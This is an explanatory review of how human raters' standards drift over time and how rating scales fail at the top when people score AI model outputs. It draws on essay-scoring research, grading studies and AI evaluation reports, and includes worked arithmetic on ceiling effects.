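# Rater drift and scale anchoring when humans score open-ended AI outputs

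## What a human rating contains

Rater drift is a change over time in how a person turns the quality of a piece of work into a score. Scale anchoring ties each point on a scale to a fixed meaning, by a written description or an example, so that a 7 means the same thing in June as it did in March. Most of what researchers know about either comes from educational testing, where people have scored essays by hand for more than a century. The same questions now arise for raters, the people who score the work of AI systems. An output is whatever they score, whether a single answer, a long document or the transcript of a whole session.

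### Where people still score AI outputs

Research plans and summaries are much harder to check automatically than answers to arithmetic problems, so a person usually has to read them. *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation* (Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish, 2026) lists several points at which human judgements enter the development of an AI system. People label data for fine-tuning, state preferences between answers for reinforcement learning, rate finished models, and produce scores for training AI judges, which are AI systems that score outputs. Testing companies rely on large pools of trained raters, many of whom make a career of it. AI developers often hire raters through crowdsourcing sites or for temporary projects, and in a small pool a few unusual raters can shift the result.

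Specialists do the scoring when the subject is technical or dangerous. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes a manual assessment of an OpenAI model by staff with expertise in virology, molecular biology and bioinformatics. Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, a document the company published about the model's abilities and risks, reports ratings by experts who had each tried to plan a catastrophic attack with the model's help. They scored the plan's feasibility from 0 to 3 and the model's "uplift" from 0 to 4, where uplift is how much the model added to what a person could find or do without it. Other researchers rate a model's behavior by reading transcripts.

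Human scores are still needed when an AI judge does the rating, because developers commonly check the judge against them. The judge may also use the scale differently from people. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) analysed hate-speech annotations by nine language models and found that the models differed systematically from human raters in severity and in how they used the scale.

### Rubrics, holistic scores and analytic scores

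A rubric describes in writing what each score requires. On the uplift scale in Anthropic's card, 0 means no useful information beyond textbooks or a simple web search, 2 means specific information that saves an expert meaningful time, and 4 means rare insights comparable to those of a world-leading expert. The rater still has to decide how much saved time counts as "meaningful".

A rubric's wording affects how much judgment the rater must supply. The Center for Assessment's *Understanding and Mitigating Rater Inaccuracies in Educational Assessment Scoring* (2020) gives an example from school testing. The original rubric reserved a score of 3 for a "thorough and accurate explanation" with at least two details that clearly supported the argument. Under the revised version, a response needed only the required concept and two supporting details. Changes of this type improved agreement between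 raters by up to 30%.

A holistic score is a single number for the whole output. Analytic scoring gives a mark for each criterion, and the scorer may then add up the marks. Anthropic used both in its April 2026 evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview. The 0–4 uplift rating is holistic. In a separate trial, biologists wrote a laboratory protocol, which graders scored on a 96-point rubric with 18 "critical-failure gates", each marking an error that would by itself make the procedure fail.

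Schipolowski and Böhme compared holistic and analytic scoring of student writing. They found that holistic and semi-holistic scales were more reliable than most of the analytic criteria, although both systems measured the same underlying trait. This suggests that splitting a score into parts does not necessarily resolve disagreement, even though each decision is smaller. The result may not carry over to every AI evaluation, because a protocol with checkable steps differs considerably from a school essay.

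### The additive equation

Whatever the rubric, a simple equation describes what goes into a score:

score = quality of the output + rater effect + noise

A human rating combines the answer's quality, as the rubric defines it, with a rater effect and noise. The rater effect is the amount a rater systematically adds or subtracts. Noise is everything that varies unpredictably from one score to the next, such as a moment of inattention. Suppose an answer deserves 7.0, the rater tends to score half a point low, and a good first impression happens to add 0.3 this time. The total is 6.8, which the rater records as 7.

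Essay-scoring research uses equations of this kind. *A Bayesian hierarchical latent trait model for estimating rater bias and reliability* describes the typical approach as a mixed linear model with a term for each rater and sometimes further terms for the time period and the rubric. Most such studies treat scores as ordered categories, since the step from 6 to 7 need not equal the step from 2 to 3. The many-facet Rasch model, covered later, is based on this idea.

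Averaging one rater's scores over more outputs reduces the noise but not the rater effect. If the noise in a single score has a standard deviation of one point, the noise in the mean of 100 independent scores has a standard deviation of about 0.1, because it shrinks with the square root of the number of scores. But if a harsh rater subtracts half a point from every score, the mean is also half a point too low.

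If every output were one point better and every rater one point harsher, the equation would give exactly the same scores. A rater can therefore be harsh only relative to something else. Eckes (2017), in *Rater effects*, distinguishes an internal comparison, with other raters' scores, from an external one, with scores assumed to be correct, usually because a group of experts agreed on them.

### The forms a rater effect takes

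In Eckes's account, raters construct an evaluation rather than reading a score directly off the output. They draw on their experience, their expectations and their interpretation of the scale. Some of the resulting distortions are common enough to have names.

Severity is a tendency to score lower than other raters, or lower than agreed benchmark scores, on work of equal quality, and its opposite is leniency. Eckes reports that severity is generally considered the most pervasive and damaging rater effect. For example, if a grader gives 5 to coding answers that colleagues would give 6, a model whose answers fill that grader's batch looks worse than it is. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish found the effect in existing data from 15 trained raters who had scored AI summaries of news articles from 1 to 7. Most raters were close to average, but three were consistently lenient and another three were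 mostly severe.

An unusually low score may reflect a worse output rather than a severe rater. In Anthropic's September evaluation, two of the chemists rated Claude Mythos 5.1 as comparable to a knowledgeable expert, and a third gave it 0. Each expert rated a scenario that he or she had developed with the model, so the third chemist may have been harsh or may have received worse help. When raters score different outputs, the scores alone can't separate output quality from rater effects.

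Centrality is overuse of the middle of the scale. A rater with this habit gives 4 out of 7 both to a flawless summary and to one with an invented fact, which makes good and bad models look alike. Treating the rater effect as a constant doesn't fully capture centrality, because such a rater scores weak outputs too high and strong ones too low. One of the 15 summary raters showed this pattern for many of the models and was also among the severe raters.

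Halo occurs when a rater's general impression of an answer influences the score on every criterion. For example, a rater might give a fluent medical answer a high score for accuracy without checking the dosages. Halo is hard to establish from scores alone because the qualities being rated can be correlated in the answers themselves. Schipolowski and Böhme found that content and structure in student texts were closely associated, while correctness of language was more distinct. That pattern may reflect how people write as much as how raters judge.

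A ceiling effect occurs when so many outputs receive the highest score that nobody can tell from the scores which are better. For example, two versions of a model might both get 10 out of 10 for most of the emails they draft, even though the newer version's emails are better. The scale often causes this as much as the rater does. In the summary data, most raters rarely gave low scores and tended to give 7 out of 7, especially for factual accuracy and coherence. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish leave open whether the summaries were that good or the raters could not distinguish the levels.

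Drift is a change in any of these habits over time. For example, a rater might give a polite refusal a 7 at 9 a.m. and an equally polite one a 6 by noon.

Older studies do not use these names consistently. In *Rating the Ratings*, Saal, Downey and Lahey (1980) reviewed more than 20 articles from three psychology journals and found conflicting definitions of the errors and conflicting ways of calculating them. Two published figures for "halo" or "leniency" may therefore measure different things.

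### Drift within a session and between sessions

In *Problems in Stabilizing the Judgment Process*, Quellmalz (1980) distinguished two kinds of fluctuation in the scoring of writing tests. She used "rater drift" narrowly, to mean a rater's gradual departure, within one scoring session, from criteria the raters had previously shared. A person who grows stricter over an afternoon of reading chatbot transcripts shows this kind of drift. "Scale instability" is a difference in how raters apply the criteria in separate sessions. For example, a panel's scale is unstable if it requires more of a "good" answer in June than it did in March.

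Current testing research uses "drift" for both. *Examining the Calibration Process for Raters of the GRE® General Test* (Wendler, Glazer and Cline, 2019) refers to drift "during or across scoring windows", and *Using Ordinal Rescore Measures to Monitor Rater Drift* (Donoghue and Sgammato, 2025) uses the word for changes between two occasions. Quellmalz's distinction still matters because the remedies differ. If a rater scores two models in one session, shuffling the outputs spreads any drift during that session roughly evenly over both, but this isn't possible when the second model doesn't exist until three months after the rater has finished scoring the first.

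### One rater, two model versions

That is the normal situation in AI development. Suppose one rater scores 100 answers from version 1 of a model in March and gives them a mean of 7.2 out of 10. In June the same rater scores version 2's answers to the same 100 questions, and the mean is 8.0. With noise left aside, the additive equation gives:

March: 7.2 = quality of version 1 + rater effect in March

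June: 8.0 = quality of version 2 + rater effect in June

Subtracting the March line from the June line leaves:

0.8 = change in the model + change in the rater

There is one equation here and there are two unknowns. Any pair of numbers that adds up to 0.8 will satisfy it:

| Change in the model | Change in the rater | Difference in mean score |
|---|---|---|
| +0.8 | 0 | +0.8 |
| +0.3 | +0.5 | +0.8 |
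| 0 | +0.8 | +0.8 |
| −0.4 | +1.2 | +0.8 |
| +1.3 | −0.5 | +0.8 |

In the fourth row the model got worse. In the last it improved by far more than the scores show, because a stricter rater hid part of the gain. We cannot tell which row is correct from these scores alone. A significance test can show that the 0.8 is unlikely to be noise, but the 0.8 is the sum of the model's change and the rater's. Scoring ten thousand answers would estimate that sum more precisely without showing how much of it came from each.

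Separating the two changes requires information from outside these two sets of scores. The method starts by having the rater score some of the March answers again in June, mixed in unmarked with the new ones. Any change in the scores for those answers would come from the rater. The aim is only to make the two sets of scores comparable, as the Center for Assessment notes of such adjustments in school testing. Comparable scores are enough to judge whether version 2 is better than version 1 without knowing which standard was right.

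Education researchers face the same problem with students. Donoghue and Sgammato warn that a change in scoring between two occasions biases the estimated change in performance. In *Resetting the Score*, Tackitt and Eubanks tracked instructors' rubric scores for a large sample of student writing over time and concluded that a rising average does not necessarily show learning.

Two of the experts who tested Claude Mythos Preview had also tested the earlier Claude Opus 4.6, and Anthropic reports that they gave the newer model higher feasibility scores on the same scenario. The newer model may have given better help, the experts may have come to count more plans as feasible, or both. In the September evaluation, biologists who had tested both Claude Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 rated the newer model equal or lower, according to Anthropic. The model may not have improved, or it may have improved while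 the experts came to expect more. Knowing which version they are scoring can also push raters in either direction, which is the reason for blinding them.

### Why agreement between raters does not settle the matter

An obvious response is to add a second rater and check that the two agree. This catches some problems, but it misses drift that the raters share. Suppose that raters A and B both become 0.8 points more lenient between March and June. For any one output in June, the expected gap between their scores is:

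(A's March effect + 0.8) − (B's March effect + 0.8) = A's March effect − B's March effect

The quality of the output cancels because both raters scored the same thing, and the 0.8 cancels too, so the gap is exactly what it was in March. The correlation between the two raters is also unchanged, because adding a constant to a set of scores does not affect correlations. Shared drift is quite plausible in a team whose members read outputs from the same new models and discuss hard cases together.

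Essay scorers know well that agreement among raters doesn't guarantee accuracy. Eckes notes that raters can show high consensus and high consistency but low accuracy, and the Center for Assessment states that agreement statistics cannot establish the amount or type of rater inaccuracy.

Agreement figures also depend on how the scores are distributed. For factual accuracy in the AI summaries, Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish found that two raters gave exactly the same score 68.5% of the time. Quadratic weighted kappa, which adjusts for chance agreement and penalises large disagreements more than small ones, was only 0.50, and they attribute this to the heavily skewed scores. Two raters who give nearly every output a 7 will almost always agree, but their scores will barely distinguish one output from another. Growing leniency can therefore raise the rate of exact agreement by pushing more outputs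 to the top of the scale.

Low agreement is still a useful warning. A second rater also helps when only one of the two drifts, because the gap between their scores then changes from March to June, but that change doesn't show which rater drifted.

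## How raters' standards move over time

Some causes of drift push many raters' standards in the same direction at once. Averaging scores across a large panel would cancel most random drift, but it doesn't cancel this shared movement. Psychologists have found such effects in people who judge dancers, short stories and photographs of strangers. Testing researchers have found less orderly drift in people who mark essays. Studies that directly observe people judging AI outputs mostly concern criteria drift, a change in what the rater counts as good.

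### Scores that rise as rating gets easier

People tend to rate more generously the longer they have been rating. In *Do Evaluations Rise With Experience?*, O'Connor and Cheema (2018) attribute this to rating becoming easier with practice. A judge who has scored hundreds of dances decides faster and with less effort than a beginner, and mistakes some of that ease for quality in the dance.

O'Connor and Cheema began with *Dancing with the Stars*, a television contest whose three core judges stayed for 20 seasons. The Association for Psychological Science's *Ratings Rise Over Time Because They Feel Easier to Make* reports a sample of 5,511 scores, and the judges' average rose season by season. To test whether the dancing had simply improved, they controlled for the experience of the professional partners and looked separately at professionals who had appeared in both the first ten seasons and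 the last ten. They also checked the guest judges, whose scores should have risen too if the dancing had improved. Those scores showed no upward trend, according to the University of Virginia's *From Amazon to ‘Dancing with the Stars,’ Judges’ Ratings Rise Over Time*.

University grades followed the same pattern. In data from 991 course sections at a large US university between 2000 and 2009, instructors gave higher grades, on average, each time they repeated a course. The typical grade rose from a B+ to an A- over about 20 offerings. That is roughly 0.02 points per offering on the usual four-point scale, too little to notice from one term to the next. Neither general grade inflation over the decade nor improvement in the instructors or students explained the rise.

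The cleanest evidence comes from an experiment in which O'Connor and Cheema had 168 students read and rate one short story a day, in random order, for a total of ten stories over two weeks. The 1,572 ratings tended to rise with each successive story. The students said that rating had become easier, quicker and more enjoyable, but they did not believe that their ratings had become more favorable, so asking raters whether their standards have moved is a poor check. In a further online study, people who found rating easier gave higher scores. This fits the proposed explanation that ratings rise because rating becomes easier, but the link is a correlation, so the explanation is less certain than the rise itself.

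Shuffling the items, the usual precaution against order effects, doesn't remove this upward drift. The stories were already in random order, and the ratings rose anyway because the drift depends on how much rating the person has done. Shuffling can only spread the drift across models that the rater scores in the same session. Suppose a rater's scores rise by 0.005 points with every output. If the rater scores 100 answers from version 1 in March and 100 from version 2 in June, each June answer comes on average 100 places later than a March answer. Version 2 therefore gains half a point from the drift alone, whatever the order of the June batch.

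O'Connor suggests warning raters about the pattern and giving them an explicit standard to hold to, but the experiments did not test this.

### Scores that fall along a series

Bromley and Koch (2022) found the opposite in *Later Is (Usually) Worse*. When participants described a series of people, their descriptions and the evaluations that followed became more negative as the series went on. They argue that people describe each new person by the traits that distinguish them from those already seen, and that distinguishing traits are more often bad than good.

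Koch, Bromley and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation in social perception*, extended the work to six studies. In one, which the website Such Science summarises, 992 participants described 20 people from their Facebook profile pictures. They used an average of 6.2 positive words for each of the first few people and 4.7 for the twentieth. In another, 987 participants watched dating show contestants introduce themselves, in an order randomized for each viewer. They described the tenth contestant more negatively than the first.

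Graders at a large US public university showed a similar decline. Pei, Wang and Li (2023), in *30 Million Canvas Grading Records Reveal Widespread Sequential Bias*, used data from Canvas, course software that by default lists students' work alphabetically by surname. Work graded later received lower scores and less polite comments. Georgetown University's *unintended consequences of order of grading* puts the difference at 3 to 4 points out of 100. When a few graders worked from Z to A, students early in the alphabet got the lower scores, which suggests that the gap came from grading order rather than from some other difference between the students.

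Students also asked for regrades more often when a grader reached their work late. Pei and colleagues take this as evidence that graders become less accurate, rather than just better at spotting mistakes. But lower scores would probably bring more complaints even if the graders were right.

The make-up of the series seems to influence which way ratings drift. In the experiments by Koch and colleagues, the decline was steeper when the people in the series had similar good qualities, disappeared when their qualities were distinct, and reversed when they had similar bad ones. A flaw stands out after a run of pleasant people, and a virtue stands out after a run of unpleasant ones. The decline also disappeared when the researchers told participants to look for similarities instead of differences.

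A batch of answers from a recent AI model may well resemble the first case. The answers tend to be competent in similar ways, so a mistake is often what distinguishes one answer from the one before it. This is an extrapolation from judgments of strangers, and a rubric that directs raters' attention to fixed requirements might weaken the effect.

Timescale might also explain why scores fell in some studies and rose in others. The declines appeared within a single series or grading queue, and the rises over days, terms or years. The same person could become stricter during each afternoon and more lenient from month to month. But the studies also differed in task, scale and type of rater, so comparing them can't establish that timescale is the reason. Pei and colleagues also cite a crowdsourcing experiment by Wang and Pananjady (2022) in which the relation between position and score varied from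 item to item. An evaluator therefore can't correct a set of scores by assuming they drifted in a particular direction.

### Practice, fatigue and feedback

Raters also learn and get tired. Meadows and Billington's 2005 review of research on exam marking describes several patterns that Morrissy proposed. Markers may be most accurate at the start, when their training is fresh, or they may improve with practice. They may also slip near the end as the deadline approaches. But in the re-marked scripts that Morrissy examined from English school examinations, it made no important difference when an examiner had marked a script.

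Farrell and Gilbert (1960) expected examiners to give more extreme marks as they went on, because of either growing confidence or fatigue. Examiners had marked the undergraduate scripts in alphabetical order, and the highest and lowest degree classes were slightly more common in the second half of the alphabet. It is unclear from the data whether confidence or fatigue was responsible. Such a change could leave the mean score the same while making the best outputs look better and the worst look worse.

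Evidence on fatigue is also mixed. Coffman and Kurfman (1968) found that people marking history papers grew harsher from the first day to the second, perhaps because they were tired or had become better at spotting errors. Palermo (2022), in *Rater characteristics, response content, and scoring contexts*, found that evening-shift raters in a US school assessment were slightly less accurate than day-shift raters. The evening shift was shorter (3.75 hours, against 6.5 for the day shift), so time spent scoring probably doesn't explain the difference. The evening raters may have arrived tired from other work, or the two groups may have differed in some other way.

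Feedback can itself shift a rater's standard. Pinot de Moira (1999) compared early checks on examiners with later checks that the examiners did not know about. Some examiners who looked lenient in the early checks looked severe in the later ones, and vice versa. They probably over-corrected after hearing about their early marking. Hoskens and Wilson had limited success using feedback during scoring to keep raters' standards steady.

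### The pull of the previous item

A score depends partly on what the rater has just read. It can shift away from the score of the previous item, which is called contrast, or towards it, which is called assimilation. After an excellent answer, an average one scores lower than it otherwise would under contrast and higher under assimilation.

Studies of essay marking have mostly found contrast effects. Meadows and Billington describe an experiment by Hales and Tokar (1975), in which student teachers gave two average essays significantly lower marks after reading five good essays than after reading five poor ones. Daly and Dickson-Markman (1982) replicated the finding with control groups, including one that rated only the target essay. Spear later had practising teachers mark real science reports, which should leave less room for impressions than essays. Two reports of contrasting quality were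 enough to shift the next report's mark, and two had a larger effect than one.

Vaughan (1991) recorded raters as they talked through their decisions. They often compared an essay with earlier ones and tended to treat the batch as one long discourse. This helps explain why a rubric doesn't eliminate contrast effects, since the most recent example is more vivid than a written description.

It is less clear whether a rater's standard depends more on the first few items scored (a primacy effect) or the most recent ones (a recency effect). Hughes, Keeling and Tuck (1980) found that contrast tended to fade after raters had marked a number of essays, and suggested that the raters had by then settled on a standard. Yet the effect was as strong when the researchers placed the unusually good or poor essays late in the series as when they placed them early. Contrast affected average essays the most.

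Attempts to prevent contrast have had little success. Hughes and colleagues warned one group of markers about it, and had another group also sort the essays into rough categories before rereading and grading them. Both groups showed about as much contrast as unwarned markers. Marking by separate criteria didn't help either. Hughes and Keeling (1984) gave markers model essays to consult while marking, but contrast persisted. They acknowledged that model essays might help more in subjects where factual accuracy matters more than written expression, so model answers might help when raters score technical AI outputs.

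The effect on a comparison of two models depends on how the evaluator orders and groups the answers. If a rater reads 20 answers from a weak model and then 20 from a strong one, contrast inflates the strong model's first few scores. If the rater scores each model in a separate session, an average answer from the strong model is surrounded by strong ones and scores lower, which narrows the gap between the models. Mixing the outputs at random gives both models similar neighbours on average, so it is a good remedy for contrast within a session, though it can't undo a slow rise between sessions.

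### Drift among essay and speech raters

Operational scoring combines all these influences, and the raters usually have training and a rubric. White (1984) reported a test at California State University in which the same readers scored two essays twice, a year apart, as part of a much larger batch. On a six-point scale, the second score matched the first in only 20% of cases and differed by two points or more in 42%. However, only two essays provide limited evidence, and careless scoring could produce such disagreement without any steady change in standard.

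Congdon and McQueen (2000) used a design better suited to detecting drift. They studied 16 trained raters who scored the writing of 8,285 elementary school students over seven days, with two raters for each piece. At the end, the raters rescored the first day's scripts. Congdon and McQueen then estimated each rater's severity on each day with a many-facet Rasch model, which separates severity from the quality of the writing. Ten of the 16 raters differed significantly in severity between the first day and the last. This undermines a common correction in which a testing organisation estimates a rater's severity once and adjusts all of that rater's scores by the same amount.

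Experience does not reliably keep raters' standards from shifting. *Rater effects on essay scoring* (Leckie and Baird, 2011) compared novice raters, experienced raters and team leaders in England. According to Palermo's summary, the groups were similar in overall accuracy and in how their accuracy changed over time, but individual raters varied significantly. But Myford (1991) found that novices judging students' dramatic performances changed nearly four times as much over a month as experts did. Judging drama may depend more on personal standards than scoring an essay with a rubric does.

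Turnover among raters seems to affect how steady a group's standards are over several years. Lamprianou, Tsagari and Kyriakou (2020), in *The longitudinal stability of rating characteristics in an EFL examination*, analysed the writing paper of a national English-language examination from 2002 to 2014. Individual raters' severity and consistency changed over time, so one year's figures were a poor guide to the next. The group developed steadier habits when the same people returned, and large intakes of newcomers disrupted those habits.

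Raters of a Finnish speaking test became somewhat more lenient as a group between 2009 and 2019. Neittaanmäki and Lamprianou (2024), in *Communal factors in rater severity and consistency over time*, followed 104 raters through 45 sessions with 59,899 examinees. A change of lead examiner could affect the raters' behavior, as could a move between on-site and remote rating. *All types of experience are equal, but some are more equal*, Neittaanmäki and Lamprianou's companion study of the same data, found that raters became slightly more lenient as they gained experience, which agrees with O'Connor and Cheema's results. Raters who skipped sessions were more likely to be inconsistent.

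Not every study found drift. Lunz and O'Neil (1997) reported that most judges in their data kept their own level of leniency over ten years, even though they retrained before each session. Webb, Raymond and Houston (1990) found a moderate correlation between raters' severity in different years, but about 20% of the raters changed a lot. Meadows and Billington concluded that the evidence was contradictory. Even if most raters are stable, an evaluator can't tell from that whether a particular rater is.

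### When drift barely affects the result

Even when raters drift, the effect on final results can be tiny. Palermo, Bunch and Ridge studied a multi-state US school assessment over three administrations, from 2016 to 2018, and measured raters' severity against answers that experts had already scored. Measurement Incorporated's *A New Study Examines Longitudinal Scoring Stability in a Large-Scale Assessment Program* (2019) reports that mathematics scoring was relatively stable and that raters became slightly more severe on short English answers. On essays, they became slightly more severe for some traits and moderately more lenient for others. The cumulative effect on students' results was less than one point (under 0.25% of the range) on scales with ranges of 432 to 582 points.

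The researchers worked for a company that scores such tests, but the finding is plausible. Drift in opposite directions on different traits partly cancels when a testing program combines the trait scores, and hand-scored answers make up only part of a student's total. Neither of these reduces the effect of drift on a mean rating from one expert on one scale.

Park (2011), in *Rater Drift in Constructed Response Scoring via Latent Class Signal Detection Theory*, reached a similar conclusion by simulation. Park generated scores from ten raters on a six-point scale, with two raters for each essay, and then shifted the standards of some raters. The outcome was the proportion of essays that a statistical model assigned to the correct quality level. With an equal workload for every rater, the results were:

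| Simulated change in the raters | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| Six raters become more lenient | 84.3% | 82.3% |
| Six raters become stricter | 84.3% | 82.5% |
| Some become stricter, others more lenient | 84.3% | 82.0% |
| Raters become better at telling quality levels apart | 61.9% | 84.3% |

Accuracy depended heavily on how well raters could distinguish levels of quality and was barely affected by changes in their severity. This is a reason for an evaluator with a limited budget to hire raters who can recognize good work before addressing small differences in severity.

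The simulation is less reassuring about raw scores. Park's model can allow for a rater who has become lenient because it estimates where each rater draws the line between one score and the next, which a simple average doesn't do. The simulated shifts were also modest. For the six lenient raters, they were a fifth to a quarter of the distance between neighbouring quality levels. Under Park's assumptions, a shift of that size would raise one rater's average raw score by very roughly a fifth of a point. This hardly matters for sorting essays into six levels, but it could create or hide a 0.2-point difference between two versions of an AI model.

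### Why a monitored pool may be steadier than one evaluator

Palermo's 2022 study found that raters as a group did not become more or less accurate over time, though individuals varied from day to day. The study covered 1,329 raters, who gave 644,670 scores to answers with known expert scores. On a scale from 0 to 2, their scores differed from the experts' by an average of 0.15. Because Palermo measured the size of the difference but not its direction, a rater who went from slightly harsh to slightly lenient could look unchanged.

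These raters had studied a rubric and a set of anchor responses, which are answers with agreed scores. They then practised with feedback and had to match the experts' scores on at least seven of ten qualifying answers. During live scoring, 5% of the answers were hidden checks with known scores, and a second rater independently scored 15%. Supervisors used the results to decide whose work to inspect. A lone specialist who reads model transcripts every few months may have no comparable source of correction.

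Using more raters also reduces the effect of drift, as long as the raters drift independently. If individual drift has a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the average drift of four raters has a standard deviation of 0.25, and the average drift of 100 raters has one of 0.05. Averaging does not reduce drift that all raters share, such as the growing leniency in the Finnish speaking test.

AI evaluators may also work in circumstances that encourage drift. Evaluations often come in bursts around model releases, which resembles the pattern of skipped sessions that was associated with inconsistency in Finland. The outputs also change because newer models make different mistakes. School raters score new students each year, but the grade level and task usually stay much the same. These are reasons to expect more drift in AI evaluation, but they are inferences from other fields and do not show how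 large the drift is.

An estimate of a rater's severity may not stay useful for long. Park describes work by Harik and colleagues (2009) on a clinical-skills examination, in which adjusting scores for rater severity worked within a period of one or two months. After five or six months, adjustments based on the earlier estimates were ineffective and could make the scores worse.

### Criteria drift

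So far, drift has meant a change in how harshly or consistently a rater applies a standard, but the standard itself can also change. Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024), in *Who Validates the Validators?*, named this "criteria drift" after watching nine industry practitioners evaluate a language model's outputs with EvalGen, a tool that suggests criteria and builds automatic checks for them. The practitioners marked individual outputs as good or bad, and EvalGen selected the checks that best agreed with their marks.

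Participants in a study by Shankar and colleagues needed criteria to grade outputs, but grading also helped them work out what their criteria were. Some graded a few outputs before writing any criteria, and even they kept refining their criteria as they read more. Some changed earlier grades. Certain criteria seemed to depend on which outputs a person had seen. Shankar and colleagues concluded that nobody can fully settle the criteria before judging outputs. That is a strong conclusion to draw from nine people and one task, but later work supports the basic observation.

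In *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs*, Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues (2026) asked experts and lay users in nutrition and mathematics teaching to write criteria for three scenarios from the prompt alone, then revise them after seeing outputs. Five language models did the same task. The criteria changed between the two stages, and those from different sources became more alike because they all now referred to features of the outputs. Experts added criteria in response to errors and lay users in response to gaps, while the language models did neither.

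A shift in standards can reasonably be called learning. A dietitian who writes a rubric for meal plans may not think to require that the portions add up to the stated calories. After reading three plans in which they don't, the dietitian adds the requirement, which improves the rubric. Holding raters to the original version would keep scoring consistent but ignore a real defect. But Szymanski and colleagues warn that criteria written by language models may fit flawed outputs too closely and reinforce their errors.

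When a rater's criteria change between sessions, scores from those sessions are not directly comparable, even if the new criteria are better. Suppose that 30% of version 1's answers contain an invented reference, but the rater doesn't notice in March and gives the answers a mean score of 7.2. By June the rater has learned to check references and deducts two points from any answer with an invented one. Version 2 invents references in only 10% of its answers and is otherwise as good as version 1. Its mean is 7.2 − (0.10 × 2) = 7.0, so it appears to be 0.2 points worse. By the June standard, version 1 would have scored 7.2 − (0.30 × 2) = 6.6, which makes version 2 better by 0.4 points.

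To correct this, the rater has to rescore the March answers using the new criterion. Adding a constant to the old scores can't correct it, because the criterion affects only some answers. Shankar's participants could rescore by clicking back to an earlier output. An evaluator who works across several months needs to have kept the old outputs and have time to rescore them.

### Longer responses

Raters may also become less accurate because outputs have changed in length. According to Palermo's literature review, Wolfe and colleagues (2016) found that the length and variety of vocabulary of student essays together explained 25% of the variation in how easy the essays were to score. Raters were more accurate on shorter essays with more varied vocabulary. Leacock and colleagues also found that raters agreed less on longer responses and on tasks that required more inference or offered many details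 to draw from.

Length may also affect the level of the score. Stewart and Grobe (1979) concluded that teachers' marks depended mainly on how long a composition was and how few simple mechanical errors it had. Longer essays may have contained more good material, so the association doesn't prove that teachers rewarded padding.

Student essays are shorter than many AI research reports and transcripts, so these effects may differ in size for AI outputs. Their direction is still a concern when a newer model writes more than its predecessor. If version 1 gave one-page answers in March and version 2 gives ten-page answers in June, a rater may miss more errors in June while applying the same standard. Rescoring the one-page answers would then show no drift, even though the rater was less accurate on the ten-page ones.

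## How rating scales fail at the top

AI models keep improving, but a rating scale has a fixed highest score. If raters keep the old meaning of each score, more and more outputs receive the maximum, which hides progress. If raters instead change what each score means to fit the outputs at hand, they can still distinguish those outputs, but an unchanged model can seem to get worse. The first problem follows largely from arithmetic, while the best evidence on the second comes from listening tests, in which people rate computer-generated speech.

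### Scores that pile up at the maximum

The ceiling effect misleads an evaluator long before every output gets a 10. Suppose a rater's standard never changes, and the quality of a model's answers follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.5 points. The scale stops at 10, so the rater gives 10 to every answer that deserves 10 or more. Three versions of the model have true mean quality of 8, 9.5 and 11, if the scale continued past 10.

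The recorded mean is the true mean minus the average amount that the cap cuts off:

recorded mean = μ − [(μ − 10) × Φ(z) + 1.5 × φ(z)], where z = (μ − 10) / 1.5

Here μ is the true mean, Φ(z) is the share of answers that deserve more than 10, and φ(z) is the height of the standard bell curve at z. For version 2, μ is 9.5 and z is −0.33, which makes Φ(z) 0.369 and φ(z) 0.377. The cap removes (−0.5 × 0.369) + (1.5 × 0.377) = 0.38 points on average, so the mean falls from 9.5 to 9.12. The results for all three versions are:

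| Version | True mean | Share of answers at 10 | Recorded mean | Recorded gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8.0 | 9% | 7.94 | – |
| 2 | 9.5 | 37% | 9.12 | 1.18 |
| 3 | 11.0 | 75% | 9.77 | 0.65 |

Both improvements were 1.5 points, but the mean scores rose by 1.18 and 0.65. A fourth version, better by another 1.5 points, would raise the mean by only 0.20. Anyone who plotted these means would see progress levelling off when it was steady, even if more answers were scored.

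The problem is also hard to see from the mean. More than a third of Version 2's answers already have the maximum score, though its mean of 9.12 seems to leave some room for higher scores. An evaluator who reports the share of top scores next to the mean will notice the problem sooner.

Real scores do bunch this way, as the many 7s for AI summaries showed. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* found that AI judges' scores also crowd near the top of the scale, with frequent ties. *Prompting Strategy Effects Depend on the Judge* (2026) describes a simple way to check whether the outputs or the rater cause the bunching. Several AI judges had given bunched scores to reference translations and summaries, which were meant to be correct. Some of the same judges then scored real systems' translations and summaries. Every judge's mean fell and its scores spread out, so the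 judges could distinguish quality when it varied more. An evaluator could test human raters the same way by mixing in some weaker outputs.

### When an output beats a 10

A rater who has given one answer a 10 may later read a better one. The rater can score the better answer above 10, give it a 10 as well, or quietly start requiring more for a 10.

Suppose every answer from version 1 got a 10 in March. In June, half of version 2's answers are equally good and the other half are better. If the rater gives the better half 11, the mean rises to 10.5, which reflects the improvement, but the size of the extra point is arbitrary and the scoring software may reject an 11. If the rater gives everything a 10, the mean stays at 10 and hides the improvement. If the rater saves 10 for the better half and gives the rest 9, the mean falls to 9.5. Version 2 seems half a point worse than version 1, although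 none of its answers are worse.

The last response is probably the hardest to detect. The 10s from March look the same in the records as the 10s from June, but a 10 in June stands for a better output. The rater may not notice the change either, just as the students who rated short stories did not realise that they had become more generous. Asking raters to write a note whenever an output seems better than an earlier 10 would at least show when the scale ran out.

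### Stretching the scale to fit the outputs

Range-equalizing bias is the tendency to spread scores over the whole scale, regardless of the outputs' absolute quality. One explanation comes from Parducci's range-frequency theory (1965), in which people judge an item partly by its position between the worst and best items in a set and partly by its rank among them. An answer worth 8 is three-quarters of the way up a set that runs from 2 to 10, but only a third of the way up a set that runs from 7 to 10. On a scale from 0 to 10, a rater who judged only by that position would give it 7.5 in the first set and 3.3 in the second.

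Cooper and Yamagishi (2023), in *Investigating Range-Equalizing Bias in Mean Opinion Score Ratings of Synthesized Speech*, measured how far listeners stretch a rating scale. They started from their 2021 test, *How do Voices from Past Speech Synthesis Challenges Compare Today?*, in which 304 people rated speech from 187 systems. Each listener rated one sample from every system on a scale from 1 ("very bad") to 5 ("very good"). The average of such ratings, called a mean opinion score, is the usual measure of quality in speech synthesis. A few of the "systems" were recordings of real people.

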